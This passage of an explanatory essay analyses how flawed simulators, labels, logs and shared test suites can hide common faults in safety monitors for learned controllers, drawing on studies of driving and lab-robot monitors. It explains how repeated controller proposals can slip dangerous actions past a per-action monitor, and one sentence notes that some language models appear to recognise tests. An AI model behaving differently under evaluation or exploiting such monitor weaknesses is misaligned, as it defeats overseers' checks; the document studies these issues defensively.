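The NRC considered asking plants to look for clusters in failure dates, which can indicate a shared cause, at an estimated cost of $25,000 per reactor per year. Neither this search nor an analysis of failure reports can find a fault that has never caused a test to fail. For such faults, the checks made before a test matter more. The most important is to ask where the test's expected values come from.

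### Does extra testing do more harm than good?

Besides causing the wear, outages and mistakes already described, extra tests give staff more chances to leave the protection disabled when it returns to service, for example by forgetting to reopen the valve between the process and an instrument or to remove a bypass. Such errors may be the largest source of systematic failures. Process Improvement Institute's *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification* attributes most systematic failures to human error, chiefly errors of this kind.

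This is a good argument against repeating the same test more often, but a weaker one against a different test. Suppose that there is a probability h that a hidden fault disables both channels, and that it would otherwise remain for T years. An end-to-end test that reveals it saves, on average, hT years without protection. If the test has a probability q of leaving both channels disabled until the next routine test, τ years later, it costs qτ. The test is worthwhile, as far as these two effects go, if

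hT > qτ

With h = 0.5%, T = 20 years, q = 0.1% and τ = 1 year, the test saves about 37 days without protection and costs about nine hours. Even if h is ten times smaller, it saves almost four days. (The values of h, q and T are only illustrations.)

Repeating the end-to-end test a year later would take another nine hours for almost no benefit, because the first pass has already made this kind of fault very unlikely. The test is therefore worth doing once, and again whenever the equipment or the procedure changes. Checking the drawings or comparing a reading with an independent gauge carries hardly any of these risks. At Fort Totten, the better test only required placing the shunt one more time.

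## Why safety monitors for learned controllers face the same problem

Some cars, drones and robots use learned controllers, which are control systems trained on data. Engineers cannot check a trained neural network against a detailed written design, because it has none, so they often add a safety monitor. This separate function watches the controller during operation and switches to something simpler when there is danger, much as a safety channel protects a plant. Developers often test the monitor in simulation, and a flaw in the simulation can leave the same hidden fault in every copy of the monitor, just as a wrong calibration sheet can leave the same fault in every safety channel.

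### How the Simplex arrangement works

Most such monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and originally let engineers try out new controllers safely on dangerous equipment. Sha (2008), one of its inventors, explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not change them, and a small checker confirms that its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

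A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor therefore checks something easier, namely whether a simple, trusted fallback controller could still recover if the command went ahead. In each control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor checks whether the machine would stay within the states from which the fallback can recover.
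4. If it would, a switch passes the action on to the motors or brakes. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the fallback, which steadies or stops the machine.

For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the recoverable states. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) did this for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They used its region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback is certain to return it to balance. For a rover that drives itself among obstacles, they instead set a safety envelope, which can limit its speed and how close it gets to nearby objects. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated compartments of one computer so that a fault in the network's software would not disturb the monitor.

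A braking rule shows how such an envelope works. A vehicle with speed v that brakes with deceleration a after a delay t needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 12 metres. The monitor should therefore brake as soon as an obstacle is 12 metres away, regardless of the controller's output.

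Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing, for example, the camera image with the controller's training data and raising an alarm if the difference is too large. Such a monitor needs no list of hazards, but it may raise an alarm at a harmless carnival float parked at the roadside and miss a child stepping out from behind a van, because that scene may resemble the training data. A rule about distance covers the child if the sensors detect her, but rules cover only the hazards that someone thought of.

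Developers need the right physics to validate a rule, but a good selection of unfamiliar inputs to validate a detector of such inputs. An alarm threshold that suits one selection may not suit another. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for learned robot controllers, includes a monitor that gave 26.5 per cent false alarms when developers would have expected 5 per cent after validation.

### What the validation shares

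A developer can test a monitor by simulating many trips, noting where the controller would crash, and counting the crashes the monitor prevents. Each step depends on software or data that may also have been used to build the controller or the monitor. The table gives a hypothetical flaw for each shared part.

| Shared part | Possible flaw | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Tyres grip better than on real roads | Emergency braking always stops the car in time |
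| Sensor model | The simulated laser scanner never misses a dark object | The monitor detects every obstacle |
| Labels | Training and test data both class cargo bikes as background | No hazard arose, so the monitor missed none |
| Fault injector | It sets the error flag that the monitor reads and leaves the sensor alone | The monitor responds to every fault |
| Logging code | It counts each alarm as a takeover, even if the fallback never started | Every takeover succeeded |

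Like the rod that lifted the float at Texas City, the fault injector in the table bypasses the part that might fail. The flaw in the simulator is like the outdated calibration sheet. If the developers of the braking rule took the deceleration of 5 m/s² from their simulator, but real roads allow only 3.5 m/s², the monitor brakes at 12 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 20 kilometres per hour. In the simulator, the car stops in time on every run because the rule and the test use the same wrong number.

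Giving the monitor its own sensors removes only some of what it shares with the controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car whose monitor used a laser scanner that the controller did not use. But both sets of sensor data came from one simulator, and the researchers had to simplify the scanner to save computing time. They also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted every earlier alert as a false alarm. This is reasonable for a car that never exceeds 50 kilometres per hour, but a three-second limit could have given the same monitor a different score.

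*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on a precisely defined test configuration or on defence against common-cause failure.

### The argument and the objections to it

The concern about monitors rests on three premises:

1. The validation of a monitor relies on parts that it shares with the controller or with the monitor itself.
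2. A fault in a shared part can change the test result without changing the real protection.
3. Every deployed copy of the monitor is identical.

A high pass rate is therefore no evidence against faults that the test setup cannot show, and any such fault is present in the whole fleet. The first claim is almost true by definition. The premises are needed to show that such faults could realistically occur.

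This limit is easy to overlook in simulation because a monitor can pass an enormous number of tests. If it deals correctly with n simulated hazards in a row, its failure probability in that simulator is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After a million passes, this upper bound is 3×10⁻⁶. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator hides a fault that would make the monitor fail in a tenth of real hazards. That alone adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³, to the probability of failure. As with more frequent proof tests, further passes would not reduce this contribution.

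#### Some monitors have a formal proof

The premise about shared parts seems to fail if a developer can prove that a monitor works in every state, because the developer then does not have to rely on a sample of simulated trips. This serious objection is why Sha wants the trusted parts to be simple enough to verify.

However, the proof also depends on assumptions. In Sha's scheme, engineers have to verify "under a given fault model" that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults in the model. The proof does not cover faults outside that model. Engineers can prove that the braking rule stops the car if the deceleration is 5, but if that number came from the simulator, the proof and the test both rely on it, so the test won't reveal an error in it.

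Proofs may also cover less than people assume. Several recent methods use a certificate, a mathematical function that proves the system safe if it satisfies certain conditions in every relevant state. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, but tests its accuracy only in experiments. According to *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a low alarm rate does not by itself show that the certificate is valid. Checking a learned certificate in every state can take too much computation, so Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking it while the system runs. Although a proof does not depend on which test scenarios developers choose, it still depends on their model of the machine and the road.

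#### Engineers validate their simulators

Engineers find errors in simulators by comparing their results with those of real machines. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex design stayed safe in simulation, but trials on a physical vehicle revealed dynamics that the model lacked, so the researchers had to add safety margins.

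A close match on average is still not enough, because a tiny error can reverse a yes-or-no answer. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) calculated how many untrustworthy measurement channels a monitor in a mobile phone network could tolerate. The answer depends on whether a certain quantity is exactly zero. In the correct model the quantity was zero, and the monitor could tolerate one channel. A model fitted to data, with an error of 0.14 per cent, made the quantity slightly larger than zero, and the answer rose to three. Al-Eryani's remedy is to set a minimum for the quantity and reject anything below it. In this case a minimum of 0.001 would have been just high enough to reject the false results.

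The comparison also covers only the conditions under which it was made. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that validation before deployment can be insufficient because developers do not yet know all the uncertainties of the environment. A simulator that matches test drives on dry roads may still model wet roads inaccurately.

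#### One update can repair the whole fleet

The lecture slides *Software Reliability Engineering* contrast the "many imperfect copies" of a piece of hardware with the "many perfect copies" of a program. The assumption that copies are identical therefore holds for the monitor's software but not for the whole vehicle, since one car may have a dirty sensor and another a badly mounted one.

Identical software has the great advantage of being quick to repair. After Buncefield, operators had to check each tank for a padlock, whereas a car maker can send a corrected monitor to every vehicle at once. But someone first has to discover the fault, and if that takes ten years, it hardly matters whether the repair takes a day or a year. An update can also spread a new fault just as quickly. Manufacturers can limit this risk by updating a small group of vehicles first and comparing it with the rest. Like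 staggered testing in a plant, this comparison misses old faults that both groups share.

#### Field data correct errors

A fault hidden by the simulator may still appear on real roads, and a large fleet accumulates operating hours far faster than any plant. Suppose a million cars each drive an hour a day. After a month without a dangerous failure, they have driven 30 million hours, enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about one in ten million hours.

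That evidence applies to one version of the software, so a manufacturer that retrains the controller every month cannot simply combine the evidence from different months. The most demanding reliability targets are out of reach even without retraining. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that experiments at this level of reliability cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

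If the vehicles upload only the episodes in which the monitor raised an alarm, the developers will never learn about the hazards it missed. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor's warnings as new training data to repair a controller and its certificate. The method improved the controllers' safety in two control tasks. It stops when the monitor finds no more violations, so it cannot repair a fault that the monitor does not detect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee correctness when the system's dynamics are unknown.

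Collision reports do not depend on the monitor, so they can expose a fault that it missed, but only after the protection has failed. Near misses would provide the same information with less harm if the vehicles recorded them independently of the monitor.

### Why a shared test makes programs fail together

Even separately written programs tend to fail in the same situations, because some situations are harder than others. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that testing the programs together strengthens this tendency.

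Take one particular demand, such as a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain. Let ξ be the probability that a program still fails on it after testers have debugged the program with a certain test suite, and let ζ be the average of ξ over all the suites they might have chosen. If two teams write the programs independently and the testers choose a separate suite for each, the probability that both fail is ζ². If both programs go through the same suite, it is

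P(both fail) = ζ² + Var(ξ)

where Var(ξ) is the variance of ξ from one suite to another. A variance cannot be negative, so sharing the suite never reduces the probability of a joint failure in this model.

For example, suppose one suite in twenty leaves out heavy rain. A program tested with such a suite has a 20 per cent chance of failing on the pedestrian, and a program tested with any other suite never fails. Each program then has an average failure probability of 1 per cent.

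| How testers choose the suites | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suite for each program | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One suite for both programs | 1% | 1 in 500 |

Sharing the test suite doesn't make either program worse on average, but it makes a joint failure 20 times as likely because both programs miss the rain tests in the same cases.

The formula applies to two programs that do the same job and come from the same kind of development. A learned controller and its monitor do different jobs, and developers build them by different methods. For programs built by different methods, Popov and Littlewood replace the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If it is negative, testing both programs with the same suite helps. That would require the suites that leave the controller weak to leave the monitor strong, and Popov and Littlewood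 say it is unclear how realistic that is. A set of simulated trips without rain seems more likely to leave both weak.

The model is also optimistic in assuming that testers recognise every failure and repair it perfectly. Testers using a wrong calibration sheet or a simulator with too much grip mistake a failure for a success. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating a wrong instruction to all development teams as a shared "test" that creates failures instead of removing them, though they left the detailed mathematics for later work. This is close to what happened to the level transmitters.

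They also don't conclude that testers should always use separate suites. If scenarios take a lot of work to write but little time to run, running both suites on both programs may be better. This makes the programs more alike, but testers also remove more faults, and the pair is usually more reliable than if each program had gone through only half the tests.

### How training the controller changes the monitor

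In a plant, demands come from the process, and recalibrating a transmitter does not change how often a tank runs dry. A safety monitor faces demands that the learned controller creates, and these change whenever the controller learns. Terrosi and colleagues describe the result with a simple product:

accident rate = rate of hazards from the controller × (1 − coverage)

Coverage here means the share of hazards that the monitor detects and defuses. It is an average over different kinds of hazard, and training changes the mixture, so it is wrong to measure coverage once and multiply it by the hazard rate of each new controller. The table gives an invented example, per million kilometres.

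| Kind of hazard | Share the monitor stops | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too close to the car ahead | 95% | 80 | 10 |
| Swerving into a gap too late | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| All hazards | – | 100 | 40 |
| Coverage | – | 80% | 39% |
| Accidents | – | 20 | 24.5 |

The controller now causes 60 per cent fewer hazards, yet the vehicle has more accidents. A developer who still assumed 80 per cent coverage would predict eight accidents, a third of the actual number. Accidents can increase in this way only if at least one kind of hazard becomes more common. If training had reduced both kinds, coverage could still have fallen, but the vehicle would have had fewer accidents.

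Terrosi and colleagues observed this reversal in simulation. In heavy traffic, one controller that had been trained further had 26 per cent fewer crashes than an earlier version when each drove alone, but 18 per cent more when each drove with the monitor. The simulated car was still very unsafe. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They conclude that developers have to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change.

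There is a way to make the guarantee independent of the controller. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, begin with a common design that fails to do so, in which the monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits a dangerous one with probability α. Many controllers respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k dangerous proposals gets through is

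1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 5 per cent, this is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after fifty. Ordinary retries are enough to produce these figures, even if the controller is not malicious.

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor work out a set of actions it classifies as safe before it checks any proposal. If the set contains no dangerous action, the controller cannot get one executed, however many proposals it makes. They prove that the chance of executing a dangerous proposal stays within a given limit for every possible controller if and only if the chance that the set contains a dangerous action stays within the same limit. Developers can then retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument.

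This seems to contradict Terrosi and colleagues, but they tested a different kind of monitor, which braked when a crash was close. For some hazards that was too late. To meet Wan and colleagues' condition, a monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still recover, in every situation the controller might create. Their proof takes as given the list of recoverable situations and a limit on the chance that the design-stage safety case is wrong. If the list is based on more grip than the road provides, the guarantee will hold in the simulator but fail on the road for every controller.

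### When the monitor itself is wrong

According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek (2026) treats the monitor as an imperfect instrument with a measured rate of missed hazards, a rate of false alarms and a distribution of delays, and derives a limit on the probability of failure over a given period. The delay matters because a late alarm can be as bad as none. In the braking example, a 0.3-second delay uses up another 3 metres of a 12-metre margin.

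The limit is valid only if the measured rates are accurate. If the simulator makes dark objects too easy to detect, so that the monitor misses 1 per cent of hazards in the test but 10 per cent on the road, the estimated risk will be ten times too low. Al-Eryani adds that the published guarantees assume the monitor's measurements are either correct or subject to random errors, and that deliberate interference violates this assumption. A fault that every copy shares is not an independent random error either, because a second vehicle in the same situation will make the same mistake.

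Some errors are unavoidable because the sensors do not show the monitor enough. Even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, as *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out, because its observations differ from the real state of the system. Wan and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose that two states require different decisions, and let δ measure how different their sensor readings are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

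α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is now the chance that the monitor's set contains a dangerous action and β the chance that it fails to allow a useful one. If bright glare makes a white lorry look almost like open sky, δ might be 0.1. A monitor that lets the car drive on in four out of five cases when the road is clear (β = 0.2) will then also let it drive on at least 70 per cent of the time when the lorry is there. No amount of testing or training on the same sensor can change this, but a radar might, by increasing δ.

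### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic in the engineers' sense. The term λτ/2, which measures the benefit of finding recent failures, has no counterpart for the monitor's code. Repeating a deterministic simulation test on the same software with the same setup gives no new information. But the sensors and brakes around the software still age and need periodic tests, and kinds of vehicle that were absent from the training data can become common on the road. A monitor may therefore become less effective even if its code doesn't change.

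Faults are also harder to define in a learned component. A level transmitter has one correct reading for each water level, but nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned component's behaviour is determined largely by data, whereas ordinary software's is determined by instructions. Bensalem and colleagues add that hazards can arise without a malfunction, because the system performs too poorly or its specification was incomplete. They also think that a perfect learned model is unlikely for any real application, while a conventional program might just possibly be free of faults. These difficulties favour monitors that check a simple rule, as long as the rule's inputs do not come from another learned model.

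Some good checks are also much easier in simulation than in a plant. Terrosi and colleagues replayed each recorded crash with the monitor switched on, which nobody can do with a real accident. Developers can insert thousands of faults without the risk of leaving one in the equipment. Al-Eryani planted a known counterexample in each of his automatic searches for errors to check that the search could find one. In the braking example, the developers could repeat every trip overnight with decelerations from 3 to 7 metres per second squared, and would find the collisions by morning. Plant operators would have to drain a tank to learn as much about a level alarm. However, the developers will only think of varying the grip if they already suspect it could be a problem.

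## Experiments on how test setups distort monitor validation

The faulty simulators, labels and logs in the previous section were invented examples. Researchers have found real problems in test images and simulators, and some published results depend heavily on how testers score a monitor or record what it does. Most of the experiments test a detector or a driving program on its own, with no fallback, so they can show how wrong a test result is but not how many accidents would follow from it.

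### Familiar objects in unfamiliar images

To test a monitor that raises an alarm at unfamiliar images, developers need one set of familiar photographs and one set of unfamiliar ones. In research, the familiar set often comes from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as hay, mushrooms and oranges. A detector inside the monitor gives each photograph a score and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Testers usually set the threshold so the detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar photographs. They then measure its miss rate, the share of unfamiliar photographs it accepts.

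Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked whether the photographs in common test sets of unfamiliar images were in fact unfamiliar. They looked through 400 random images from each set and counted an image as familiar if it contained an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. By this standard, 59.5 per cent of the images from the Places set and 57.0 per cent of those from the Species set were familiar. Only two sets had less than 5 per cent familiar images.

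Some of the errors were visible from the labels alone. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, although hay is a familiar class. Someone had to look at the pictures to find the other errors. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and many examples of a striped texture are pictures of zebras.

These errors make detectors look worse than they are. If a share c of the supposedly unfamiliar images is familiar, then

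measured miss rate = c·a + (1 − c)·m

where a is the share of those familiar images that the detector accepts, and m is its true miss rate. The table uses c = 57 per cent, as in Species, and two invented detectors.

| Detector | Familiar images accepted (a) | True miss rate (m) | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses an unfamiliar image | 95% | 0% | 54% |
| Overlooks objects in the background | 50% | 20% | 37% |

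A tester who trusted the last column would choose the worse detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong neural network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which the scoring counted as a mistake. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and so rejected the image, which the scoring counted as correct.

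Cleaning the test sets lowered the miss rate more for the better method. On Species, the rate fell by 25.6 per cent for a simple detector that relies on the network's confidence, and by 33.2 per cent for one that measures how far an image lies from the training data. Before the cleaning, more than 85 per cent of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained familiar objects.

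Overstating a monitor's miss rate is an error on the safe side, like the steam generator valves opening too early, but it can still lead a developer to install the wrong monitor.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, a new set of 5,879 unfamiliar photographs, and inspected every one. They paired it with simple artificial images that test for particular weaknesses, such as not noticing when a camera fails. A surprising number of detectors had trouble with these images, especially those that did well on photographs. A detector that scored well on photographs could therefore still miss a broken camera.

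### Unfamiliar images in the familiar set

The familiar set has errors too. An earlier project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet photographs used for such tests and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 classes. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had two annotators examine each of these independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 655 photographs were clearly unfamiliar, 962 contained a familiar object, and 980 remained unclear. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray".

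With the original labels, rejecting the barb counts as a false alarm. The errors also affect the threshold, which testers set so that the detector rejects 5 per cent of the familiar set, or 2,500 images. If the detector correctly rejects all 655 unfamiliar images in that set, only 1,845 rejections remain for the images that really are familiar, or 3.7 per cent of them. The threshold is then slightly more lenient than the testers intended, and more so for better detectors.

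Rozumnyi and colleagues then used the 655 photographs as an unfamiliar test set. The table shows the lowest miss rate that any of 21 detectors achieved on each set, using a single image classifier.

| Unfamiliar test set | Familiar objects removed? | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | No | 1.2% |
| Places | No | 25.3% |
| Species | No | 40.2% |
| Samples from 11 older sets | Yes | 12.2% |
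| NINCO | Yes | 16.9% |
| The 655 photographs | Yes | 65.0% |

Even among the three cleaned sets, the miss rate ranges from 12 to 65 per cent. Chance does not explain this range, because the sampling error for 655 images is less than 4 percentage points. The 655 images are unusually hard because the people who compiled ImageNet had mistaken each of them for a member of a familiar class. The 65 per cent miss rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a detector would fail in ordinary use. The 1.2 per cent rate is not one either, unless the monitor will mostly be used on images of unfamiliar plants.

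Another of their experiments shows how much a detector's results can improve when it is given information about the test. Some detectors compare each photograph with two lists of names, one of familiar classes and one of other things. The best detector's miss rate was about 51 per cent when a language model wrote the second list, but fell to 6 per cent when the researchers instead supplied the correct names of the objects in the 655 photographs.

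The researchers did this to find a lower limit and do not present it as a usable detector. But developers who compile such a list while looking at the test images could get part of the same improvement without noticing. On the road, there would still be objects that are on neither list.

### The same scenarios in two simulators

A pedestrian-warning system can pass a test in one simulator and fail the same test in another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested such a system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system warns the driver about people in front of the car but does not brake.

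Each scenario had one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous cases, meaning collisions or near misses. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Original result | Missed in the other simulator | Detected in the other simulator | No longer dangerous |
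|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan, pedestrian missed (229) | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan, pedestrian detected (171) | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC, pedestrian missed (236) | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC, pedestrian detected (164) | 0 | 64 | 100 |

The 38 scenarios in the second row matter most for safety, because a developer using only PreScan would have recorded all of them as successes. They make up 22 per cent of the cases in which the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan.

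Borg and colleagues had tried to make the scenes alike by removing buildings and shadows. Some differences remained, such as the pedestrian's clothes and way of running, and mountains that hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. Each simulator also used its own models of sensors and motion. The researchers could not say which difference changed the results, and nobody can tell which simulator was right without trials on a real road.

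The search for scenarios probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it picked cases that were dangerous in one simulator, and even a small change in the motion could make them harmless in the other. This could account for many of the cases in the last column but is a less natural explanation for the 38 missed pedestrians. The simulators did agree at high speeds. When the car drove at 72 kilometres per hour or more, the system missed the pedestrian in every scenario the search found.

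Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, and later researchers have tried this. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two general-purpose simulators to test lane-keeping software. Together, the simulators predicted the software's failures on a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular physical system) better than either did alone. The method prioritizes failures that occur in both. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) likewise predicts that tests will be more reliable when the simulators agree.

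For a safety monitor, though, ignoring failures that appear in only one simulator would be dangerous. If Borg and colleagues had counted only the misses that occurred in both simulators, they would have discarded 151 of the 229 found in PreScan. Each disagreement is worth investigating because it points to a fault in the monitor or in one of the simulators. Agreement between simulators doesn't prove a result correct either, because they can share an error, as two gauges can.

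A test may also differ from operation because of the system under test, since some language models show signs of recognising tests.

### Different results from one simulator

Running a scenario twice in the same simulator can also give two different verdicts. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, show an example from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. From the same starting point, the car avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another. Both runs look realistic. In a different scenario, the car drives normally in one run, but in another it leaves the road for no apparent reason, enters a car park and crashes into a building.

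Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator and driving software. Depending on the combination and the safety requirement, between 1 and 74 per cent of the tests passed on some runs and failed on others. The rate was lowest in a simple setup that checked only whether the car stayed in its lane. When they ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once.

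In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used 220 short routes in CARLA, each with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The verdict changed between identical runs in 43.6 per cent of the scenarios. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most.

The CARLA simulator can behave unpredictably, partly because its game engine runs many calculations at once and does not always finish them in the same order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds that physics calculations and image rendering can also make simulators unpredictable.

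In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues found that the verdict changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though a consistent verdict can still be wrong. The two rates are not directly comparable because they used different driving software and scenarios with MetaDrive. Its scenarios also have no pedestrians or cyclists.

Repeating an unstable test makes a miss less likely. If a scenario ends in a crash on 20 per cent of runs, one run will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, but ten runs will all miss it only about 11 per cent of the time.

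Some researchers discard unstable tests instead. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) left out the 1 to 5 per cent of tests whose results changed. This gives a tidier data set, but it may remove the close calls that a monitor has to deal with, such as a car that sometimes just misses a bicycle.

Unstable results can also make a useless monitor look effective. Suppose a tester records 100 crashes and replays each one with the monitor on. Sixty recur on every run, and the other 40 come from scenarios that crash only half the time. A monitor that does nothing will appear to have prevented about 20 crashes. To correct for this, the tester can also replay the crashes with the monitor off. If 80 recur without the monitor and 30 with it, the monitor has prevented 50 out of 80, or 63 per cent, not 70 out of 100.

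### What counts as a success

Testers may measure the wrong thing even with good images and a repeatable simulator. In work from 2022 and 2023, Guérin and colleagues proposed scoring a monitor by the hazards it prevents instead of the unfamiliar inputs it flags. The two scores can differ widely because a controller may make mistakes in familiar scenes and handle unfamiliar ones well.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar. The controller makes a dangerous mistake in 400 of them and in 400 of the 9,000 familiar ones. One monitor is designed to detect unfamiliar scenes, and flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Another is designed to detect signs of a mistake, and flags 70 per cent of the scenes with a dangerous mistake and 5 per cent of the rest.

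| Result | Monitor for unfamiliar scenes | Monitor for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes flagged | 90% | 31% |
| Dangerous scenes flagged | 47.5% | 70% |
| Needless alarms | 970 | 460 |

The monitor that detects mistakes appears much worse when it is scored on unfamiliar scenes, but it detects more hazards and raises fewer than half as many needless alarms.

In PreScan, the pedestrian-warning system detected the pedestrian in 171 of the 400 scenarios, but 396 ended in a collision. The system leaves braking to the driver, so a warning does not always prevent a collision, and these collisions are not failures of the system. To estimate how many collisions it would prevent, a tester would also need to know how early each warning came and how quickly drivers react.

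The choice of hazards also affects the score. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) develops monitors for laboratory robots. A language model translates written safety rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into a fixed format, and a program turns the result into monitors. One of the paper's tests has 70 unsafe scenarios, but the available types of monitor cover only 54. The other 16 need types that do not exist yet, for example to track reactions that give off heat.

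| Source of the monitors | Scenarios caught | Share of the 54 covered | Share of all 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 13% | 10% |
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 63% | 49% |
| Trained language model | 41 | 76% | 59% |
| Correct translations | 54 | 100% | 77% |

If the researchers had written scenarios only for hazards that their monitors cover, correct translations would have scored 100 per cent. The other 16 scenarios, for hazards the monitors do not cover, show a gap that better translation could not close. The row without a safety layer is just as useful, because it shows that the scoring credits seven catches to a system with no monitors. The trained model therefore adds only 34 of its 41 catches.

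According to the paper's summary, the method reduces unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The robot had monitors in both cases, and the higher figure comes from rules that the language model translated before its special training. Monitors built from simple text patterns gave 34.2 per cent. The figures therefore measure the benefit of better translation and do not show how much safer the robot is with monitors than without them.

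### Violations that the monitor records

Yang and colleagues also ran their monitors in a simulated laboratory, where a learned controller carried out 14 tasks such as pouring and heating liquids. The safety layer itself logged the violations, between 0.2 and 0.6 per episode depending on the task. If the monitors detect a share d of the violations and V really occur, the log will contain

logged violations = d·V

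If an average of one violation occurs per episode, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of violations logs 0.9 per episode. If three occur, a monitor that detects 20 per cent logs 0.6, so the less safe robot has the better record. A monitor that detects nothing logs zero violations, however many occur. The robot without the safety layer has no count, because that layer keeps the log.

Yang and colleagues state that the safety layer logs these violations, and they use the runs mainly to show that the monitors do not hinder the robot. The evidence for that claim is better, because success depends on whether the robot completed its task. The average success rate was higher with the safety layer in all 14 tasks, although results varied a lot between runs. In one heating task, the rate rose from 33 to 47 per cent. The layer intervened in fewer than 0.5 per cent of control steps.

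In a pouring experiment, the researchers scored the runs afterwards from recordings, so they could include a robot without the safety layer. With the full layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, and the number of runs in which the robot completed the task rose from three of 30 to 12 of 30.

The main text describes this scoring as independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, it replays each run through "the same compiled-monitor checker". The scoring is independent in that it works whether or not the layer was active, which makes the comparison fair for violations that the rules define. But it uses the same rules as the monitor, so if the list of incompatible chemicals lacks a dangerous pair, neither will detect the robot mixing them. A chemist who examined the final contents of each beaker could find such a gap.

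A log can also miss events because it doesn't record often enough. In the Pro-SiVIC tests, the simulator sent data 25 times a second, but the receiving software was too slow and lost about a fifth of the messages. A car at 20 metres per second travels 0.8 metres between two messages, or 1.6 metres if one is missing. Borg and colleagues counted a distance of up to 1 metre as a near miss, so a lost message could have hidden a near miss. They therefore ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that the losses then made no difference.

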